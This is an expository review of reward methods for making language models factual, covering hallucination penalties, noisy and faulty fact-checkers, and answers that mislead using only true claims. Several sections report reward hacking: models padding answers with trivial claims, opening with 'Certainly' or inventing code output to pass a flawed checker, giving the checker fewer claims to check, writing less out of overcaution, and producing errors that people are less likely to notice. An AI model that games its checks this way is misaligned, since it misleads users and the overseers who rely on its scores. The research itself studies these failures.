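*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a February report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes this as one of two ways to exploit a simple penalty for hallucination. The other is to become overcautious and write less. Most of the model's reward comes from a task score between 0 and 1, based on a list of criteria for a good medical answer. The company trained its previous model mainly on such criteria. Once that model met the common ones, it tended to add rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which increased the risk of errors.

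The new reward combines the task score with a penalty for claims that the checker refutes or cannot settle. A program first groups claims with nearly the same meaning and counts each group once, so repeating a true statement in different words doesn't help. It then computes

penalty = total weight of refuted and uncertain claims / total weight of all claims

The weight is meant to make errors in the main diagnosis count for more than errors in side remarks. It measures how closely a claim resembles the most similar sentence in the answer, which is a doubtful measure of importance. A trivial remark in its own sentence gets nearly the full weight because it resembles that sentence almost perfectly, while a drug dose in the middle of a long sentence may get less. Grouping should stop repetition, but a model could probably still dilute its errors with many different trivial facts.

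Baichuan also varies the strength of the penalty with the task score:

reward = task score − g × penalty

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (task score − 0.85)))

| Task score | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A weak answer loses almost no reward for its errors, and only an answer that meets most of the criteria receives the full penalty. This lets the model learn the task before errors have much effect on its reward.

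Because of this gate, an answer with a higher task score can earn a lower reward, even when its share of errors is the same. If 20% of an answer's weighted claims are wrong, a task score of 0.80 gives a reward of about 0.78, but a task score of 0.90 gives only about 0.72. This can happen whenever the penalty is above 8%. Near the end of training, the model's average penalty was well below that, so the problem probably affected only its worst answers.

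In training, the gated penalty worked as Baichuan intended. With no penalty, the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. A fixed penalty lowered the rate but severely damaged medical reasoning. With the weights and the gate, the rate fell to about 3.5%, and the task score stayed close to that of the model trained without a penalty.

The final models show the same pattern on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders score against lists of criteria:

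| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 at high effort | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Refuted claims fell by almost half, while the task score fell by about one point. The test's checker worked like the one used in training, but it used a stronger model to extract claims and ran fresh searches instead of relying on stored verdicts. This makes the result somewhat more convincing than a test with the training checker would have been.

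The stored verdicts were necessary because thousands of claims needed checking at every training step. If a new claim closely resembled an old one, the program reused the old verdict, which avoided about 85% of the searches. But the program can treat two claims as nearly identical when they differ only in a dose, even if one dose is safe and the other is not. Baichuan acknowledges this and relies on the grouping and weighting to limit the effect of such errors, but neither checks the new dose.

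Baichuan also examined whether the model's statements agreed with its own internal knowledge. After factual training, the share of claims refuted by the checker that agreed with this knowledge rose to 44.9%. The report concludes that the training taught the model no new facts and mainly stopped it from contradicting its existing knowledge. Some of the gain was therefore in honesty, even though the reward measured only agreement with medical sources.

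### Later comparisons found smaller gains

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* compared the Meta reward, including its relevance term, with the binary reward on five models. Here are the average percentages over five sets of questions. Recall is measured against a target number of supported claims.

| Model | Precision before | Meta reward | Binary reward | Recall before | Meta reward | Binary reward |
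|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

The two rewards performed almost equally well, and neither changed any model's average precision by more than 2.5 points. But the Llama models gained a lot of recall, so they stated more supported facts at about the same error rate. Chen, Asai and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their trained model made as many correct claims as before but fewer false ones.

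The disagreement is sharpest for Qwen3-8B on biographies. In the original paper, the binary reward lowered the hallucination rate by 30 points. In the comparison, precision fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two experiments used different training questions and different checking models, and either difference could matter. The researchers who ran the comparison were also promoting a rival method, calibration-aware generation, which performed best. They had less reason to find the best settings for the other two methods, and a reward that depends so much on the drift penalty could easily do badly with the wrong settings.

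In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues, who had no competing method of their own, tried to reproduce five factual training methods, including FLAME and the Meta reward but not the binary reward. Using FLAME's original design and a model with 70 billion parameters, they obtained higher factual precision on biographies than Lin and colleagues had reported (54.2% against 47.9%). Lin and colleagues had also reported no loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary training, but the win rate in the reproduction was 37.7%.

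The Meta reward raised precision only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests. The number of supported claims fell on both. This run used only a tenth of the original training steps and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The results suggest that a scaled-down version of the method achieves little, but they don't show whether the full version's results would reproduce.

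Amatya and colleagues then trained the same Llama model with all five methods and tested the results in the same way. None of the methods substantially improved the model. The Meta reward produced one small but statistically significant gain, raising the combined score for precision and recall on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342 when only relevant claims counted. But that model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 42% to 23%. Nearly all of that drop came from the imitation stage, which preceded reinforcement learning and changed the format of the answers.

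A method called FAITH, which its developers had designed for short questions, achieved the highest precision on biographies. Its reward favoured very short answers, and when asked for a biography, the model typically replied with about one word. It averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

True but irrelevant claims were also common, appearing in 36% of the biographies by the model trained with the Meta reward. The reward was higher for answers that contained more of them, and the relevance term did little to offset this, as expected from its small weight. But the other methods that gave long answers had similar or higher rates, up to 46%, so the training had not obviously made the problem worse. The run was short, and the model had not yet learned to raise its reward by adding irrelevant facts.

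Counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. These drops are upper limits, because people agreed with only 55% of the relevance filter's decisions to remove a claim. Even so, the filter changed the scores more than most of the training did.

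## Which errors does a checker miss, and what does training do to them?

Fact-checkers such as VeriScore make mistakes often enough to affect training. The effect depends less on how many mistakes they make than on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. But if a checker passes one kind of false answer more often than others, training can make that kind more common.

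### Random mistakes

Suppose a checker passes a bad answer with probability a and fails a good one with probability b. A good answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a bad one earns a. If r is the true reward (1 for a good answer, 0 for a bad one), a single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, and it scores two models, one that answers a question correctly 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. A perfect checker would give them average scores of 0.60 and 0.40, while this one gives them 0.52 and 0.38. The gap is smaller, but the better model still scores higher. If the checker instead accepted 70% of wrong answers and rejected 50% of correct ones, the averages would be 0.58 and 0.62, and training would favour the worse model. The better model scores higher as long as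 the two error rates add up to less than 100% and depend only on whether the answer is correct.

The formula covers only answers that the checker judges. "I don't know" usually earns a fixed reward, so when the checker wrongly rejects correct answers, declining can still earn more reward than answering correctly, as happened with the rule-based checker in the TruthRL experiments.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random mistakes do to GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to some prompt. In their simplified model of training, p changes at the rate

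−η × (1 − a − b) / σ × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of 1 − a − b determines the direction. If a + b is below 1, bad answers gradually disappear, however noisy the checker is. If it is above 1, good answers disappear instead. When Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems, its accuracy rose or fell on either side of this boundary as predicted.

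False rejections slow learning most in its last stage. Late in training, taking ten times as many steps cuts the share of bad answers by a factor of about 100 with a perfect checker, but only about ten with a constant rate of false rejections. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which is small when nearly every answer passes, so a rare bad answer gets a large penalty. False rejections keep the spread wide and so shrink that penalty.

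Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short programming problems. They reversed the test results for all the answers in a group with probability p, the noise rate. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of its update, so the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 60% of its normal size at 20% noise. The trained model's score stayed within one point of the noise-free result (0.890) at noise rates up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. There were only 90 validation problems and a few training runs, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

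The distribution of the noise also mattered. At a rate of 10%, reversing the results for whole groups of answers gave a best score of 0.891, while reversing each answer's results separately gave 0.864. This is probably because separate reversals scramble the comparison between answers that GRPO relies on.

The amount of label noise that training can tolerate varies by model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports little loss in most settings when up to 30% of labels are corrupted. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70% of labels corrupted, while a Llama model got worse in both subjects once corruption reached 50%.

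Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier findings that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from answer keys that were entirely wrong. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. After they removed these, the model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. They also tested human errors in training examples for writing database queries. They had to correct 62% of a sample of 600, and training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

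These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues, who drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with a reversed verdict in one round would usually get correct verdicts in later ones. But a wrong answer key causes the same errors every time. For that question, b is 1, because the correct answer always fails and the answer that matches the key always passes.

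### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A checker with a low error rate can still steer training towards false answers if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose a checker catches every false answer except inventions too obscure for any source to contradict, which it always passes. If these make up 2% of the model's false answers at the start, a is 0.02. If the checker also fails 10% of correct answers, a + b is only 0.12, and the formula for random mistakes predicts that training will succeed. But the inventions always score 1, while correct answers score 0.9 on average. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to write only obscure inventions, and a would rise towards 1 as the model moved towards that policy.

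In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied whether training actually gets there, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could add one known fault at a time to the checker and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

| Planted fault | What the models learned | True accuracy |
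|---|---|---|
| Fails correct answers that use a common format | To avoid the format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Fails correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector | Rose much more slowly |
| Passes answers close to the correct one | To get close enough | Stopped improving too early |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
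| Passes anything containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Fell almost to zero |

When the checker wrongly failed good answers, the damage was limited because the models found another way to give a correct answer that passed. Wrongly passing bad answers did more damage. Once every answer contained "Certainly", every answer earned the full reward, and GRPO had no differences left to learn from. Adding that word was harmless, so accuracy did not change. But models that wrote "Python" also tended to invent results, and the reward reinforced both.

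Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how often the rewarded pattern appeared at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common patterns that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones tended to fade. In the example of the obscure inventions, the risk is therefore greater for a model that often writes them than for one that seldom does, because the second might never learn that they are highly rewarded.

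A checker that makes fewer mistakes can produce a less accurate model. When the faulty checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted them on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because the reward favored consistent overestimates or underestimates. A developer who chose between two fact-checkers by their average accuracy could pick the worse one for training.

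Using a perfect checker for one training step in ten mostly prevented the early plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it for half the steps. For factual claims, the closest equivalent is careful checking by experts, which is far too expensive at that rate.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar problem without planting any fault. Instead of running tests on each program, they had a language model predict whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a score of 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one also passed more wrong ones. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in more than one way.

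### Trusting some verdicts more than others

A developer who can tell which verdicts are doubtful can give them less influence. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for the factual claims in a model's reasoning. It splits the reasoning into atomic claims and records which tokens express each one. A checking model then compares each claim with the evidence and gives it a score r, from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported).

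The program then deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and repeats the check. If the score hardly changes, the verdict may depend on the claim's wording and not on the evidence, so it gets a low weight. With Δ as the size of the change, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2))

Let A be the weight that GRPO gives to the whole answer. For the tokens that express the claim, FARCA replaces it with

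(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Suppose an answer did well, with an A of 1, but contains a claim that scores −0.8. If removing the key sentence moves the score to 0, w is 0.96 and the result is −0.73, so training discourages the claim despite the good answer. If removing it moves the score only to −0.76, w is 0.35 and the result is +0.36, so training still encourages the claim, but less strongly because of the doubtful verdict.

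In a pilot test with human labels, each of three checking models was right more often when its score depended more on the key sentence. Xie and colleagues then trained two 3-billion-parameter models. Across four tests of hallucination, FARCA's average was 1.75 points higher than the best rival method's for the Qwen model (25.4 against 23.6) and 2.2 points higher for the Llama model. When they gave every verdict full weight, regardless of its estimated reliability, the Qwen average fell by 0.9 points. Estimating reliability therefore helped a little, about as much as linking each verdict to the right tokens.

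The weight indicates whether a verdict depends on the evidence, so it can't correct for wrong evidence. If an obituary gives the wrong birth year, deleting the sentence with that year changes the score a great deal, and the mistaken verdict gets a high weight. Invented claims that the evidence never mentions get only a weak penalty, because there is no key sentence to delete and the score barely moves.

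### Errors that people fail to notice

People also act as checkers, both when they rate answers for training and when they read the finished model's output. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. One would expect this if raters' mistakes follow a pattern, since training doesn't penalize errors that raters can't see.

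In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such errors in models that answer questions about images. They assembled 2,728 items and had five volunteers judge each source item within 20 seconds. The set included 1,114 items with errors that people readily noticed, such as a cloudy sky described as cloudless, and 715 with errors that most people missed or took a long time to find, such as a boat described as wooden when the picture hardly shows its material. The remaining 899 contained no error.

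In their training method, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns

−c × (1 − h)

where h is the share of people who judged the item correctly. With a c of 1, a mistake costs 0.2 if four in five people judged the item correctly and 0.8 if only one in five did. The program raises c when these weighted mistakes exceed a set budget and lowers it when they fall below. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards. All wrong answers to one question carry the same penalty, so the division would cancel the difference between questions that the penalty is meant to create.

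The table shows accuracy on the hard-to-notice items, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Reward for accuracy only | Heavier penalties for hard-to-notice errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9 | 44.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9 | 58.9 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7 | 56.8 | 65.1 |

The heavier penalties added between 5.78 and 9.72 points to what the accuracy reward achieved, and overall accuracy rose slightly as well.

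Pang and colleagues then collected 100 wrong image descriptions from each of the three versions of the LLaVA model and had ten people judge them without knowing which version had written them. The judges detected 70.0% of the errors from the untrained model, 60.0% from the model trained only for accuracy, and 77.2% from the model trained with the heavier penalties.

The drop from 70% to 60% could happen without the model learning to deceive. Suppose people notice 70 of a model's 100 errors and miss 30. If training removes 40 of the noticeable errors and 10 of the others, people will notice 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%. The detection rate falls even though people miss fewer errors, 20 instead of 30. Readers who trust the better model more could still end up worse off, because a larger share of its mistakes look right.

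This evidence is about images, where the person judging an answer can look at the picture. Someone reading a biography usually has nothing to compare it with, so more errors would probably be hard to notice, and it would take more work to determine which ones.

### Misleading answers made of true claims

An answer can also pass a perfect claim-by-claim check and still mislead. Suppose these are the facts about an invented accident:

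> In March, an engineer reported cracks in a bridge. In April, the council postponed the repairs. In May, the engineer took a job in another city. In June, a lorry slightly over the weight limit crossed the bridge, and it collapsed.

Every statement in the following versions is true:

| Method | Version | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A lorry over the weight limit crossed the bridge, and it collapsed. | The driver was to blame |
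| Order | The council postponed repairs to the bridge. An engineer reported cracks in it. | The council didn't know about the cracks |
| Emphasis | Six sentences about the lorry, and a brief mention of the cracks and the postponed repairs | The cracks hardly mattered |
| Implication | The engineer who inspected the bridge left her job a month before it collapsed. | She had done something wrong |

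All four have a factual precision of 100%. Measuring recall could catch the omission, but a standard recall score would give the cracks the same weight as any other missing fact. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives the example of two answers about the number of planets. One omits that there are eight and the other omits that Venus is one of them, but both get the same precision and recall.

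Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested how well checkers detect events presented in a misleading order. They had a language model split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had the model write them up as a continuous story. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, the outing comes first and seems to have provoked the violence.

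The test measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a version with its order shuffled, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore, which checks each atomic claim separately, got 50.5%. AlignScore, which checks whole sentences, got 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini, which read the entire text, did best at 64.2%. These are older and mostly small models, and current ones may do considerably better when they read a whole text. But a stronger model can't help much if it still receives the claims one at a time, because splitting the text has already removed the order.

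This gap is fairly easy to narrow, since the order of events is itself a fact. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also verifies the order, and it outperformed existing claim-level and sentence-level methods by over 8%. A checker also has to accept stories that use flashbacks properly, so *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026), which creates fake news by reordering real events, includes true articles that begin with a later event and clearly mark what came before.

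Checking who was responsible for an event is harder than checking the order of events. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026), three commercial models rewrote about 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a story told by an assigned narrator, such as a witness or a historian. Two other models then looked for changes in who did what to whom. For example, changing "The army burned the village" to "The village burned" leaves out the army without contradicting the original sentence.

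Of 1,445 stories about disasters, crimes and attacks, 562 contained no claim that contradicted the article. At least one judge found a distortion of responsibility in 34% of these 562, but both agreed on a distortion in only 27 (about 5%), so the true rate is very uncertain. About two in three of the distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction made the perpetrator seem less responsible.

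Across the whole collection, both judges found such a distortion in 6.4% of stories but only 0.4% of summaries, which are closer to ordinary factual answers. The instruction to adopt a narrator's voice evidently causes many of these distortions, so a model that answers factual questions plainly should produce fewer of them.

Omissions are hard to catch because the checker has to know what is missing. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models given only a message and its context could often tell how readers would interpret it, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, especially when it did so by omitting information. Detecting omissions becomes manageable when the checker has the full story. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares the impression left by a news preview with the one left by the complete article. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on such comparisons detected misleading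 omissions as well as a 235-billion-parameter model, and could edit the headline to correct them.

Checkers based on formal logic can also miss errors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, cites a system for financial claims that accepted none of 600 incorrect ones, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. But the survey also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support.

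None of these studies trained a model against a claim-level checker, so the effect of such training on misleading answers is unknown. Judging by the reward formula, the best possible policy would keep fair and misleading accounts of the bridge in the same proportion as the starting model, because both earn the same score for precision. A second reward for pleasing the reader could change that proportion by favouring the misleading account if readers liked it better. So could a checker that rejects whatever it can't confirm, because it would discourage statements about motives and causes, which are often hard to confirm but may be what makes an account fair.

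### Who decides what counts as true?

To penalise misleading accounts, a developer needs a standard for fair ones, and careful people can disagree about that standard. Park and colleagues selected 50 cases that had divided their model judges, and three of the researchers labelled them independently. In 32 cases, the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred, and the three researchers agreed unanimously on 13. In the other 18, the judges had disagreed about whether the narrator's point of view justified the change. The researchers agreed on only two of these, and their overall agreement was slightly below chance. One considered the change justified in 15 of the 18 cases, another in two. Park and colleagues therefore publish each verdict separately instead of taking a majority vote.

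Reinforcement learning can't leave open what counts as true, because every answer needs a score. Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 for explicit standards of truthfulness for AI systems, but warned that political interests could capture the bodies that apply them. The main advantage of a fixed, published standard is that outsiders can check whether a developer follows it. Without one, somebody still decides what counts as true, but the decision is hidden in an answer key, a list of trusted websites or the instructions to a judge model. A fixed standard also has few drawbacks for dates, doses and quotations, because informed people rarely disagree about them for long.

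In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue against relying on a checker. They say developers oversimplify truth when they equate it with agreement with the "ground truth" in their data. In their view, eliminating falsehoods before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to compare answers with, and they doubt anyone could create one. They also think fine-tuning favours easily verified facts over questions with several defensible answers. They still want the law to require developers to align their models with the truth, but through open, democratic processes and with a range of representative sources.

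However, consulting more sources doesn't by itself make an answer more balanced. Suppose 60% of historians favour one explanation of a war and 40% favour another. If the answer key contains the majority view, the first explanation scores 1 and the second scores 0. If the reward is the share of historians who agree, they score 0.6 and 0.4. In both cases, the model gets the highest reward by always giving the first explanation and never mentioning the second.

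A developer could instead reward the model for reporting the split, which a survey of historians could confirm. But the developer would still have to decide whose views to count. A survey of medical researchers and a count of websites, for instance, could give very different splits on the safety of a vaccine.

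## Can agreement with a source, or with itself, stand in for truth?

A developer who doesn't want to decide what is true can check something narrower, such as whether an answer is grounded in a supplied document, or whether a model's statements are consistent with each other or with what it has already learned. A program can check parts of both as easily as it checks a chess move, but false statements can pass either check.

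### A mask for exact quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that backs up each answer with a quotation. The system sends the question to Google Search and shows the model the pages it finds. The model then writes a claim, the title of a page and a quotation, with special marks around each part. Constrained decoding limits the quotation to text that occurs in the page, just as it can limit a chess model to moves the rules allow.

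Exact quotation has all five properties that make legality checkable. A string of words either occurs in the page or doesn't, the program has the whole page, the search always ends, it takes very little computation, and it can rule out a wrong token before the model produces it. The mask makes every quotation exact. Without it, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief fine-tuning.

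But the guarantee covers only the quoted words, and an exact quotation can reverse its source's meaning. Suppose a newspaper writes, "It is not true that the mayor resigned on Monday." A model could claim that the mayor has resigned and quote "the mayor resigned on Monday". Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, but the model could still cherry-pick. Suppose a medical report reads, "The drug reduced pain in the first trial. Two larger trials found no effect." A model could quote the first sentence in full to support the claim that the drug works. Menick and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. GopherCite may make it worse by stating its claim first and then producing a quotation to support it.

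Someone has to read a quotation to decide whether it supports a claim. Menick and colleagues paid people to judge whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to verify it. They trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. In some versions, they also used it for reinforcement learning. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

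Exact quotation did little without this training. When the researchers gave the original model a few examples and forced it to quote exactly, only 20.7% of its explanations were plausible and supported.

### Supported and still false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters compared the same answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones, only 22.2% were both true and informative, against 21.2% for the original model, which gave no quotations. The share of true answers, informative or not, fell from 31.0% with the original model to 22.4% with GopherCite, probably in part because GopherCite nearly always gave a definite answer.

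When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that accurately reported the company's slogan. The quotation was exact and raters accepted it as support, but the answer was false.

A true answer would have been hard to support with a quotation, because people rarely write that an energy drink doesn't make wings grow. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, since it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%. Many true negative statements have no such article, and Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to establish. Requiring a quotation therefore excludes some true answers, in addition to letting some false ones through.

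### Rewarding answers that stay within a document

Language models have since replaced people in judging whether a source supports a claim, which makes it practical to use grounding as a reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined such a reward with one for refusing to answer in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering earns more on average than refusing whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. The training data also included mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no answer.

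For long answers, the researchers collected web documents of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and had a language model write a question about each. A judge model split each answer into claims and compared them with the document. The reward was

reward = s − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × thinness penalty

where s is 1 if the document supports every claim and 0 otherwise. The thinness penalty is 0 for a rich answer and 1 for one that gives only the minimum. Compared with a minimal answer, a rich one therefore earns more on average unless the extra detail lowers the chance of a fully supported answer by more than 20 percentage points.

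The table shows results on FACTS Grounding, a test of long answers based on a supplied document. The last two columns follow from the number of claims and the share the judge accepted.

| Model | Fully supported answers | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B before training | 35.0% | 14.2 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| MiMo-7B after | 82.3% | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 47.1% | 8.5 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
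| Qwen3-4B after | 82.4% | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

Training removed most of the unsupported claims, but also about half of MiMo's supported ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary reward left the number of correct claims in biographies almost unchanged. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues dropped the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. That penalty seems to have kept the answers of the model trained with the binary reward from shrinking too far. The test also counts an answer with no claims as fully supported, and the same model served as judge in training and testing.

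Wang and colleagues tried to stop answers from shrinking by rewarding them for containing as many claims as the original model's. The answers got longer, but this version was the least accurate of those they compared on all three tests of long answers.

On the short questions in SimpleQA, the reward for refusing cut MiMo's wrong answers from 51.1% to 12.4%, while its correct answers stayed at 1.9%. But in a separate experiment, refusal depended on the prompt. Half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

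### Hiding the answer from the checker

A checker that reads an answer alongside the evidence may accept the answer because it sounds right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, try to prevent this by having one model play three roles:

1. The Solver answers a question using a set of documents.
2. The Proposer turns the claims in that answer into questions, and records the Solver's answer to each.
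3. The Checker answers these questions from the documents, without seeing what the Solver wrote.

The Checker tries each question several times, and its most common answer is compared with the Solver's. The reward is 0 if the answers match on every question and −1 if any differ. This reward trains the model as both Solver and Checker without an answer key.

In practice, MARCH checks only numbers. If the Solver writes that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing, the Proposer generates the question "How many people will take the bar exam in Beijing?", and the Checker must answer it from the documents. A program can then compare the Solver's number with the Checker's as easily as it compares a mathematics answer with an answer key.

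Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its score on FACTS Grounding rose from 57.1% to 85.2% after training on biomedical questions and to 80.1% after training on general ones. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the version of each model that did best on the tests. Across seven tests, the all-or-nothing reward gave an average score of 61.3%, compared with 55.5% for a penalty proportional to the share of mismatched claims.

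The Solver and Proposer can also avoid the penalty by giving the Checker less to check. The number of questions fell during training, and it fell faster when the reward trained the Checker too. Telling the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline, but claims without numbers still go unchecked.

A question can also pass the Solver's error on to the Checker. Suppose a report states that revenue rose by 12% and the Solver writes that it fell by 12%. The Proposer might ask, "By what percentage did revenue fall?", and a careless Checker would answer 12, matching the Solver. Hiding the Solver's answer stops the Checker from copying a mistake, but the Solver and Checker share one network, so a confusing passage could still mislead both in the same way.

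### Rewarding faithful steps in a search

A model that searches the web can reach a correct answer while ignoring the pages it found. Zhou, Feng and colleagues looked for this in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), using Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that alternates between reasoning, searching and reading. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the answer key. Across seven question sets, its reasoning properly used the retrieved text 60.8% of the time on average. A version with an added reward for correct formatting was right about as often, but its reasoning properly used the text only 36.3% of the time.

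The researchers' own method, VERITAS, adds a small reward for using the evidence:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × faithfulness to the retrieved text

Another version also rewards final answers that follow from the reasoning. To score faithfulness during training, Zhou and colleagues taught a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate the judgments of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

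| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning faithful to the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Both rewards from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Correct answers first, faithfulness added later (VERITAS) | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Rewarding faithfulness from the start made the reasoning more faithful but barely improved the answers. Zhou and colleagues consider this reward hacking, so they introduced the reward gradually after the first pass through the training data.

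They conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers, but the results on individual question sets only weakly support this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose by 4.2 points and faithfulness by only 0.5. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points and faithfulness by 17.1. The scoring model used in training also graded the tests, so some of the gain in faithfulness may reflect that model's scoring biases.

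All the searches ran on a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so even a perfectly faithful answer could be out of date.

### A penalty for contradictions

Consistency can be checked without any document. Let A be "Rex is a poodle" and B be "Rex is a dog". A implies B, so B is true whenever A is, and a consistent model should not give A a higher probability than B. A simple penalty for breaking this rule is

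penalty = max(0, p(A) − p(B))

If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.3. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering p(A) or raising p(B). Computing it requires no facts about Rex, so it doesn't indicate which change is right.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) gives a more general penalty that works for any rule in propositional logic. It treats each statement as a separate coin toss with the model's probability, and takes the negative logarithm of the chance that the results obey the rule. The only result that breaks "A implies B" is A true and B false, which has a probability of p(A) × (1 − p(B)). The loss is therefore

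semantic loss = −log(1 − p(A) × (1 − p(B)))

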